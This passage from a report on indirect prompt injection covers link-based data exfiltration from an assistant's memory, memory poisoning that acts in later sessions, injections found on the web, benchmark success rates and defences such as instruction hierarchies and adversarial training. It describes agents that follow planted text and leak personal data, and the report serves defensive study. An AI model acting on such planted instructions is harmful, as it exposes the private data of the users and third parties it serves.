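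In July 2026 the researcher Ayush Paul published a way round the rule as "The Memory Heist". Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Claude could also follow links in pages it had already opened. Paul exploited this loophole by building a site whose pages offered a link for each letter of the alphabet. The site presented itself as protected against abuse and told AI assistants to identify themselves by finding their user's name, one letter at a time. For a user called Anna, Claude would follow the link for A, then the link for N on the next page, and so on. Claude chose only among addresses that the attacker had prepared, but the sequence of its choices spelled the name.

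Under Anthropic's rule, the user only had to give Claude the site's address or ask a question for which the search tool returned the site. Claude then followed the links itself. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which came from Claude's memory of earlier conversations. The site showed the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who checked the page in a browser would have seen something else.

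Tencent's *Why AI Agent's Memory Becomes Attacker's Data Goldmine* (2026) describes a local reproduction in which the attacker reads the stolen details from the web server's access log. On the user's side, the attack appears as a series of visits to one website. None of the URLs contains anything that looks like a name, so a filter that checks each request for personal data would let them all through.

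The method is slow. If each page offers n links, one visit conveys at most log₂ n bits. With 26 links, that is about 4.7 bits, or one letter. A twelve-letter name takes twelve visits, but a one-megabyte passport scan, or eight million bits, would take about 1.7 million. In practice, the rule on addresses therefore protected large files but not short facts such as names, home towns and account numbers.

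Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the vulnerability by removing Claude's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched. Claude can still choose among search results, but to exploit this, an attacker would first have to get a suitable set of pages into those results.

### Injections that act in a later session

Unlike Paul's attack, which read the assistant's memory, memory poisoning writes to it. Planted text leads an agent to save a false note, which the program then loads in later sessions.

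Suppose that on Monday the receptionist asks for the usual summary, and a message in the mailbox gets the assistant to save a false note that the hotel sends copies of guest documents to a certain archive. The assistant writes a normal summary, and no data leaves that day. On Thursday the manager asks the assistant to send the week's registration forms to the accountant. The program loads the note along with the hotel's genuine preferences, and the assistant also sends a copy of the forms to the supposed archive.

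The delay helps the attacker in several ways. Thursday's session contains no message from a stranger, so a detector that scans incoming mail has nothing to flag. The false note now comes from the assistant's own memory, where it is stored with the hotel's real preferences. The later session may also have a different purpose and involve far more sensitive data than Monday's. An investigator would have to trace the note back to Monday's summary to explain the leak, which is possible only if the program recorded when it saved each note and from what source.

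An attacker can also plant a note in the agent's memory that stays inactive until the user brings up a topic such as money or health. PulseAugur's *Trojan Hippo attack weaponizes LLM agent memory for data exfiltration* summarises research on such an attack, which needs only one tool call with untrusted content. According to the summary, success rates against models from OpenAI and Google were high, even after many harmless sessions.

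If several people share an agent, text that enters through one user's session can harm another user. A blog at Princeton University describes 2025 research in which a malicious user gets a fake system message into an agent's memory, and the agent later mishandles an ordinary request from somebody else. The attack starts as a direct injection, because the attacker types into the agent, and reaches the second user as an indirect one. The researchers tested it on agents that handle cryptocurrency, where it misdirects payments, but the memory of a shared mail assistant would have the same weakness.

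Getting the note saved is probably the harder part with recent models. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* reports that most well-known basic attacks fail against Claude Opus 4.6 and later versions. Rehberger still got Opus 4.7 to save false memories by using an image generated by ChatGPT. He found that giving the model a puzzle works well, perhaps because a model trained to reason through problems treats the planted text as a problem to solve.

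Coding agents keep their memory in files. Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco found a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that the change lasted across every project, session and restart. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.50, according to jcmunera's *When the AI Forgets What It Knows*. An update like this stops attackers from using the same flaw again, but it may not remove false notes already in memory, depending on how the vendor writes it. Users may have to check their memory files themselves.

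One variant starts with a click and needs no hidden text on a page the agent reads. Some websites have buttons that offer to summarise an article with AI. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, and that request can include an instruction to remember something. *AI Memory Poisoning in the Wild*, by giriaryan694-a11y, demonstrates this based on a Microsoft security post from February 2026. Because the request arrives as the user's own message, even a model that ranks its sources correctly would give it the user's authority.

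### What attackers have done so far

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak, the Cowork attack and The Memory Heist were all demonstrations by researchers. They prove that real products would have leaked real data, but there is much less evidence that criminals took any.

People plant instructions on the public web. In the spring of 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that stores two to three billion web pages each month. Its researchers looked for phrases typical of injections, had the Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the first matches were articles about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, requests for AI summarisers to add context, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and text meant to keep AI agents away. A few were crude attempts to steal data, one of them evidently a website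 author's experiment. The researchers found no significant use of the advanced exfiltration methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

Google also ran the search on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The base seems to be small, so the increase shows growing interest more than growing danger. The search also had large gaps, because the archive leaves out most social media, the method could miss unusual wording, and no web archive contains email, which carried the injected instructions in both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak.

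Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports a worse situation in *Fooling AI Agents*. Based on the company's own monitoring of web traffic, it says attackers are now using indirect injection. In one case from December 2025, a page advertising a scam product carried 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Other pages tried to get agents to delete databases, buy a subscription or reveal a company's contact list. The last of these would leak personal data if it worked.

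But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which an injection like the one on the scam page had fooled a deployed ad reviewer. It also graded attacks by the attacker's goal, because defenders can seldom see which ones succeed. A page that orders an agent to delete its database therefore counts as "critical" even if every agent ignores it. Google found similar commands to delete users' files but thought them unlikely to work, so the two studies differ more in how they label such attacks than in what they found.

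Some attacks show signs of organisation. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several domains and took this as evidence of shared tools, though neither it nor Google saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. ThreatCluster's *Zscaler AI Manipulation Campaigns Exploit Indirect Prompt Injection Techniques* summarises two live campaigns that researchers at Zscaler, another security company, later identified. One disguised a payment scam as technical documentation, so that an agent following the instructions would send money to the attacker. The other promoted a fake cryptocurrency site. Both aimed to obtain money, which attackers can spend at once, whereas they have to sell stolen personal data or use it in a further fraud.

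Criminals can also buy tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint, an email security company, found sellers offering generators for malicious emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the offers appeared on closed criminal forums. Proofpoint describes the techniques as still experimental, and the advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but not whether the tools work. Still, three of the four generators produce material that arrives in a mailbox or calendar, where Google's search could not have found it.

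None of these investigations documents a confirmed theft of personal data through indirect prompt injection. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency was investigating what *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes as a breach by an AI agent. The agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. On that account, an intruder used the agent as a tool, and nobody had diverted an honest user's assistant. The Muse leak did expose a real person's address, but it involved no planted text.

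The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none have happened. A theft through an email leaves nothing on the public web for researchers to count, and the victim may never notice it. Microsoft could give an assurance about EchoLeak because it runs Copilot and can examine its own records. A company whose employee used Deep Research in July 2025, before OpenAI's fix, had no such records of its own.

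## How often injected instructions succeed

Almost everything known about how often injections work comes from tests, because real thefts leave so few traces. A tester gives an agent an ordinary task and some invented private data, plants instructions in something the agent will read, and checks whether the agent carries them out. Published success rates range from 0% to more than 90%, partly because some models are more vulnerable than others and partly because tests differ in how many tries the attacker gets, which tools the agent uses, and what counts as a success.

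### One attempt and many attempts

The attack success rate per attempt is the share of attempts that succeed. The rate within k attempts is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a tester sends the hotel's assistant 200 different malicious messages, resetting the mailbox each time, and three get it to send the passport scan. The rate per attempt is 1.5%, but the scenario counts as a success in the rate within 200 attempts. An attacker who can keep writing to the hotel needs to succeed only once, so the rate within k attempts matters more to them.

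If every attempt had the same chance p of succeeding, and no attempt's outcome had any bearing on the others, the two rates would be related as follows:

rate within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. The reported rate for 15 attempts is 2.0%.

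Rounding explains some of the gap, since "0.2%" can stand for 0.15%, which would give 2.2%. The rest probably comes from differences between the cases. For example, if no attack ever worked in 96.7% of cases and each attempt worked 6% of the time in the other 3.3%, the average per attempt would still be 0.2%. But 15 attempts would break only 2.0% of the cases, because most attempts would be spent on cases where no attack could work. This split is invented, but for any given average, unequal chances always lower the success rate within k attempts.

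Other models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the November 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which come from an earlier Gray Swan test.

| Model | Success at 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
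| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The clearest evidence for uneven chances comes from a different test in the Opus 5 card, in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 were in the same scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about nine of them would have been breached at least once. The average would therefore understate the risk for an operator whose product resembles the weak scenario.

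### Small rates in millions of sessions

An attacker who wants personal data rarely needs a particular victim. Anthropic points out that a single text planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. Suppose people run ten million agent sessions a day, and the agent reads a planted instruction in one session out of a thousand. At a success rate of 0.2%, 20 of those 10,000 daily attacks would succeed, or about 7,300 a year. At the 3.1% that Anthropic measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, 310 would succeed every day.

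The one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess, and the true number could be far lower. The data theft attempts Google found on the public web were also cruder than benchmark attacks, so fewer of them should succeed.

An average success rate can also understate the danger. A rate of 0.2% could mean that every attack works once in 500 tries, or that one attack in 500 works every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds the reliable attack can send it to everybody. The final version of ShadowLeak was this reliable, working in every repeated test. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so the same message could divert thousands of agents on the same day. A session-by-session calculation gives a sensible long-run average but is of little use for estimating how bad the worst day would be.

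### A banking agent that leaks what it has seen

The main test aimed at personal data comes from *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, June 2025), which examined whether an agent would leak whatever data it came across while doing its task. The test used the banking part of AgentDojo, where an agent with 11 tools handles 16 everyday tasks for the customer of a fictitious bank. AgentDojo already included some attempts to steal data, but only data from sources within the attacker's reach, such as a security code that arrives by email.

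The planted text was disguised as an important message from the customer and asked the agent to email certain details to an outside address before continuing with the task. Of its four versions, one asked for the account balance and address, one for the password alone, and two for the password together with one or two other details. The 16 tasks and four versions gave 64 combinations for each model.

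The six models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 (70B) and Llama-4 (17B). Most leaked something in around 20% of cases, and Llama-4 did so in 40%.

Success rates differed sharply by type of data. Attacks that requested only the password failed every time on every model except Llama-4. Attacks that requested other data but not the password succeeded in 93% of cases on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55% on Llama-4. Some models disclosed the balance and the city but, in the same answer, declined to give the password because that would be a security risk.

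Alizadeh and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any sensitive detail leaked, so they also counted leaked passwords separately. When the attacker asked for the password and one other detail, only two models disclosed the password: GPT-3.5 Turbo in three of the 16 tasks and Llama-4 in two. When the attacker asked for two other details, more of the models leaked a password at least occasionally. Requesting a password along with other details apparently makes it look more like part of an ordinary form.

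The researchers attribute the models' caution to safety training, which seems likely. But that caution covered the wrong data, or at least too little of it. A customer can change a leaked password in a minute but can't change their date of birth, and changing their address would require an expensive move.

For most models, the share of customers' tasks completed also fell by 15 to 50 percentage points under attack, though it rose slightly for GPT-3.5 Turbo. This drop partly overlaps with the attacks' success rate, because AgentDojo counts a task as completed under attack only if the agent causes no harmful side effects. An agent that pays a bill correctly but also emails the customer's address to a stranger therefore gets no credit for paying the bill.

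A small experiment on GPT-4o varied what the attacker knew. The attack succeeded in about 12.7% of cases when the planted text addressed "the model" on behalf of "the user", 16.8% when it named both correctly, and 11.1% when it used wrong names. The experiment seems to have used the same 64 combinations, in which case these differences amount to only a few cases. They suggest that knowing the model's and user's names helps an attacker, but that the attack can succeed without them.

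Because 16 tasks is a small sample, Alizadeh and colleagues used language models to help generate 32 more, covering over 30 types of personal data. Across all 48 tasks, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded about 15% of the time on average. They worked best when the customer's own request involved looking up account information, managing a profile or handling security alerts, and less well during payments. An instruction to fetch and send personal details stands out less in a session that already consists of fetching them. None of AgentDojo's built-in defences stopped every leak in the larger set, although two had done so in the original 16 tasks.

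All six models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how their successors would behave. The wording of the attack was also fixed, so a determined attacker could probably have succeeded more often even then. The method is still useful because few later tests record which details an agent gave up.

### A company secret sent through web search

A second 2025 study, *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, October 2025), tested many more models, 28 in all, but targeted only one piece of data. Each model ran in an agent that could open web pages and search a company's internal documents. The user asked the agent to summarize a blog post, where white text on a white background told it to look up a secret about an internal project, add it to a web address and open that address. ShadowLeak used the same route. The researchers counted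 an attack as successful when the secret reached their server.

They wrapped the instruction in 89 different templates and produced 12 versions of each, one of them unchanged and the others reworded, translated into Hindi, encoded or otherwise disguised. That made 1,068 attacks per model, and the researchers tried each of them once. Some of the results:

| Model | Share of 1,068 attacks that succeeded |
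|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0% |

Model size did not explain these differences. Models from the same company tended to have similar scores, which led Rall and colleagues to attribute the differences to the companies' training and safeguards. Disguising the templates mostly made them less effective. The unchanged templates worked best, succeeding over 12% of the time across all models, and the versions in binary code never worked because no model could decode them. Several of the most successful templates had been public since 2023, so developers could have trained their models against them.

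The zeros at the bottom of the table likewise show only that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano withstood well-known attacks, each tried once. gpt-oss-20b scored 1.0% in this test but was far more vulnerable in Ye and colleagues' experiments, especially to forged reasoning. The two tests differ in their tasks and in how they count successes, but a low score against old attacks doesn't predict a low score against new ones.

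### Results for the models of 2026

The Gray Swan benchmark behind the figures for Opus 5 is designed to avoid outdated attacks. Gray Swan built it with AI developers and with the British and American government institutes that test AI. It has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Competitors in a red-teaming contest looked for planted text that would make leading models do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money. The benchmark uses 1,130 of those attacks, selected because they worked across several models.

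Anthropic published these results in July 2026, apart from the one for Fable 5, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
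| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its rivals' models as the public can use them, possibly with safeguards, so the difference in test conditions should not have favoured Claude. Still, the results deserve some outside checking because Anthropic published them and its own model ranked first. The 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna also suggests that its perfect score on Chang and colleagues' unaltered AgentDojo cases was weak evidence that it could resist prompt injection.

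Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant. However, the card's summary also describes the model as "more likely than previous models to follow malicious" instructions.

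These statements seem to conflict, probably because they concern text that arrives by different routes. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes a problem in which the model follows instructions inside text that a user has pasted, and advises developers to mark such text. If the card refers to this weakness, tests that plant instructions in tool output would miss it. For example, when a receptionist pastes a guest's message into the chat window and asks for a translation, the guest's words arrive inside the user's tags. A model that has learned to trust users and distrust tool output would then trust any instructions an attacker had put in the message. People often paste emails and documents into chat windows, so a good score on tool output should not reassure an operator whose staff work this way.

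Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's budget model released in October, largely matched the company's most capable models in resisting adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. On the Gray Swan benchmark it did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, mostly in scenarios where it operated a graphical interface.

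OpenAI expresses its results as robustness, the share of attacks that fail. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), the company reported 99.99% robustness for GPT-6 Sol against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. This means that about one direct attack in 10,000 and about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. The 2.87% success rate for indirect attacks is close to the 3.1% that Anthropic measured at one attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the tests are different, so the similarity doesn't show that OpenAI made no progress between the two models.

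For a comparison across companies that includes Google's Gemini 4, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* is useful, though it comes from a company that sells AI security. PromptArmor took long professional tasks from an existing benchmark, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks modelled on those its researchers had found in real products. The attacker's aims include stealing data, installing ransomware and manipulating systems. The results are for five attempts, apparently meaning that one success in five was enough:

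| Model | Success rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error overlap for most models ranked next to each other near the top, so their exact order means little. The gap between generations is more reliable. Fewer than a quarter as many attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra as against GPT-5.6 Sol. But newer models aren't always safer, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did worse than its predecessor Kimi K3, which scored 31.4%.

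Injected instructions succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, and in 10.0% within only five attempts on PromptArmor's. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in high numbers, but it may well be right that existing benchmarks use outdated attacks. Its tasks are also longer, which could give planted text more chances to work. A success rate for Opus 5 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

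### Why one model has many success rates

The Opus 5 card includes three more tests, with attackers who adapted their attacks or chose them by hand. The table shows results for Opus 5 and Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic doesn't offer in its consumer app. Both used extended thinking, reasoning at length before acting. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

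| Test | Attempts per scenario | Opus 5, safeguards off | Opus 5, safeguards on | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Mythos 5, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.41% (11 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 0.46% (3 of 14) |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

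Opus 5 looks most vulnerable in the browser when measured per attempt, but in coding when measured by scenario. Attacks succeeded in a third of the coding scenarios and a twelfth of the browser ones, though the coding attacker had 20 times as many tries. Mythos 5's results differ enormously between surfaces. It failed in more than half of the browser scenarios, which its coding results gave no reason to expect.

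Testers use the word **surface** for the means by which an agent encounters outside text and acts on it. A coding agent reads files and command output. A browser agent reads pages that anyone may have written, and an agent that operates a computer sees screenshots, which can show the programs' own buttons and a stranger's text in one picture. Following on-screen instructions is also a normal part of using a computer, which may be why agents have been so vulnerable when using graphical interfaces. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack in a coding test. With a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts produced a successful attack in 78.6% of scenarios, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

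The hotel's assistant differs from all three because it reaches the mailbox through a connector, which returns messages as text in labelled fields. Alizadeh's banking agent and the Deep Research agent in ShadowLeak worked in much the same way. The Gray Swan benchmark covers such tools, but the totals above combine their results with those for coding and computer use. An operator choosing a model for email therefore has less relevant data than one choosing a model for programming.

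**Safeguards.** Most published tests measure the model alone, with the filters that surround it in a finished product switched off. When safeguards are on, Anthropic's probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. In the browser test, another program could also block dangerous tool calls, and together they reduced the 29.7% for Mythos 5 to zero. In coding, the probes lowered the attack success rate for Opus 5 by two thirds but hardly changed the rate for Mythos 5, where the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Differences this small are probably noise.

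Anthropic points out that Cowork always runs with probes, so the rates without safeguards overstate the danger to its users. For a company that builds its own agent on the same model, those may be the more relevant rates, because the safeguards are part of Anthropic's products.

The zeros are impressive, but when a test finds no failures in 129 scenarios, the true rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The Decoder's headline, that Opus 5 may have solved the problem in browsers, is fair only if real attacks resemble those 129 scenarios. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

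A fixed set of attacks becomes easier to resist every year, as developers learn what is in it. Anthropic retired its previous Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and it warns that fixed sets can give a false sense of security. An adaptive attacker instead revises the attack after seeing how the model responds. Anthropic has tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work.

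For the coding test, Gray Swan's automated adaptive attacker practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models, before Anthropic used it against Opus 5. In the computer-use test, it could improve its attacks directly on the test cases. The low attack success rates in the coding test therefore show how well Opus 5 resists attacks developed for its predecessors. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have succeeded in more scenarios.

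Anthropic considers its tests harsher than real conditions because a real attacker doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks detection with every further attempt. That is true of a company's private agent, but anyone can open an account with a popular assistant and refine an attack by sending themselves malicious emails. The victim then receives only the final version. Researchers developed EchoLeak and ShadowLeak on real products in much this way.

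Extended thinking also affects the success rate, but not in a consistent direction. In coding, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.0% of attempts with extended thinking and 17.4% without it. In the browser, the rates were 31.5% with it and 17.8% without it. An operator who changes this setting to save money or time may be changing the agent's security without knowing it.

### What a success rate leaves out

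Success rates don't measure how much personal data an attack exposes. In most of these tests, an attack counts as either a success or a failure, so an agent that gives away a guest's first name gets the same score as one that sends every passport scan in the archive. The Gray Swan and PromptArmor totals also combine data theft with deleted files and other harm, so they don't show how many of the successful attacks exposed personal data.

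Differences in how much data an agent can reach can easily outweigh differences between models. Suppose attacks succeed 0.2% of the time against an agent that can read a mailbox of 30,000 messages, and 2% of the time against one that can read only the 30 messages its task requires. If a successful attack exposes everything within reach, each attempt exposes an average of 60 messages from the first agent and 0.6 from the second, a hundredth as many, even though attacks on the second succeed ten times as often. Real attackers seldom take everything, since their channel for sending data out may carry only a few characters at a time, but no published success rate accounts for that limit either.

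The sensitivity of leaked data is harder to quantify. Alizadeh and colleagues came closest, by recording whether passwords leaked along with balances and addresses. A similar test for a hotel would have to distinguish between booking dates, passport numbers and guests' notes about medical conditions. It would also record how many people each leak affected, and whether they used the agent or, like the guests, had never heard of it.

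Attack success rates leave out some data exposure. If planted text makes the assistant search for a passport scan but the model stops before sending it, the attack counts as a failure. But the scan is now in the context window, and a copy may remain in the provider's logs. An agent can also have a low attack success rate because it does nothing, as Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes did in Rashidi's study. Anthropic avoided this problem in its browser test by choosing environments in which the agent always sees the attack.

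The tests described here also don't cover leaks that unfold over several sessions or that need no attacker. A test that ends on Monday would not detect a false note in the assistant's memory that has no effect until Thursday. Muse could therefore have given out Robb's address even if it had passed all these benchmarks.

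## Training, prompt design and detectors

Developers can lower these success rates by training the model to disregard planted instructions, and operators can lower them by marking outside text before the model reads it. Separate software can also inspect the incoming text or the actions the model proposes. Each of these defences makes an agent less likely to obey an attacker, but none gives the guarantee that a rule enforced by ordinary code can.

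### Training on an instruction hierarchy

An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of roles that developers train a model to follow. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, which adds a top level for the model provider's own rules (the system message). The operator's rules (the developer message) rank next, followed by the user's message and then tool output.

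They define the hierarchy as a process of elimination. Let B₀ be all the responses the model could give, and let Cᵢ be the responses that would satisfy the instructions at level i. Working down from the top level:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response belongs to both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise

The model ignores an instruction if no response could satisfy both that instruction and the higher-priority ones. Suppose the hotel's rules forbid sending guest documents to outside addresses. No response can obey that rule and also send the attacker the passport scan, so the model ignores the attacker's instruction.

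Without such a rule, the definition misses the hidden extra task described earlier. A response that summarises the mail and also sends the scan satisfies both the receptionist and the attacker, so their instructions do not conflict. To cover this case, a developer also has to teach the model that tool output cannot add tasks. OpenAI's later tests do count any task outside the user's request as a failure.

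Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's responses and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Each exercise had a high-priority instruction, such as never revealing a PIN, a gap for a lower-priority message, and a short program to check the response. A second model, acting as the attacker, wrote a message for the gap, saw whether GPT-5-Mini broke the high-priority instruction, and revised the message until it ran out of tries. The researchers kept the tasks simple so that the model would fail because it ranked the instructions wrongly, not because the task was hard.

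A model can also score well in such training by refusing everything that looks suspicious. The researchers therefore included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones, such as questions about a password that the operator had said was not confidential, and counted refusing them as a failure.

Training raised the average share of attacks that the model resisted across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so about one attack in eight still worked. The model's answers to ordinary questions got slightly worse. They beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 71% of comparisons before training and 66% after.

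### GPT-Red and adversarial training

IH-Challenge trained the model against an attacker that did not learn. OpenAI next trained both the model and the attacker. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks designed to defeat it, and it works better if the attacks keep getting harder.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that indirect injection was difficult for automated attackers because no single grader can cover everything an attacker might want. By December 2025, OpenAI had an automated attacker that could test planted text on a simulated browser agent and revise it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the attacker used the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see, to make these revisions. One of the attacker's emails caused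 an agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents the successor, a model trained by self-play against a varied group of defending models. One round of training works roughly as follows:

1. A scenario gives the defender a task and specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack.
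2. GPT-Red writes an injection, sees how the defender responds, and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward if it causes a valid failure. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
4. Training adjusts both, so GPT-Red has to find new attacks as the defenders improve.

In a hotel scenario, GPT-Red would control one message and receive a reward if the assistant sent the scan. The assistant would receive a reward if it wrote the summary without sending anything. Refusing to open the mailbox would keep the assistant safe from the message, but it would receive no reward.

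After this training, OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. The company keeps GPT-Red private. The training strengthens whatever internal processing led GPT-5.6 to ignore planted text and finish the job, rather than giving it an explicit rule about emails. That processing could be a general ability to keep the user's request separate from the material it reads, or familiarity with the kind of text GPT-Red writes.

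GPT-Red is a strong attacker. In a copy of a public red-teaming contest, it broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. It also attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut prices and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. Forged reasoning, which worked so well in Ye and colleagues' experiments, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol. Indirect injections were harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives their success rates as 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest.

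GPT-Red supplied the attacks for both training and testing, so these figures could partly reflect the models' familiarity with its attacks. The Gray Swan benchmark suggests this, because it ranks the three models in the opposite order, with Luna by far the weakest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's indirect scenarios resemble those of the contest that Gray Swan's benchmark grew out of. The rankings therefore probably differ because people wrote the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark, while GPT-Red wrote those in OpenAI's test.

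OpenAI continued the training for its next model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share that succeeded fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. In PromptArmor's test, which OpenAI did not design, the share that succeeded fell to a little under a quarter of its earlier level. If the training is responsible, it helps against attacks OpenAI did not design, but less than OpenAI's figures suggest.

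In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had also found injections that spread like a computer worm in simulations (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). Agents copied the planted text into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against such attacks.

### Marking untrusted text

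Operators usually can't retrain the model, but they can change how the program lays out the model's input. The program can mark the start and end of every incoming message, with a standing rule that the model must treat the text in between only as material to work on. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting. The program can also repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, a method called prompt sandwiching.

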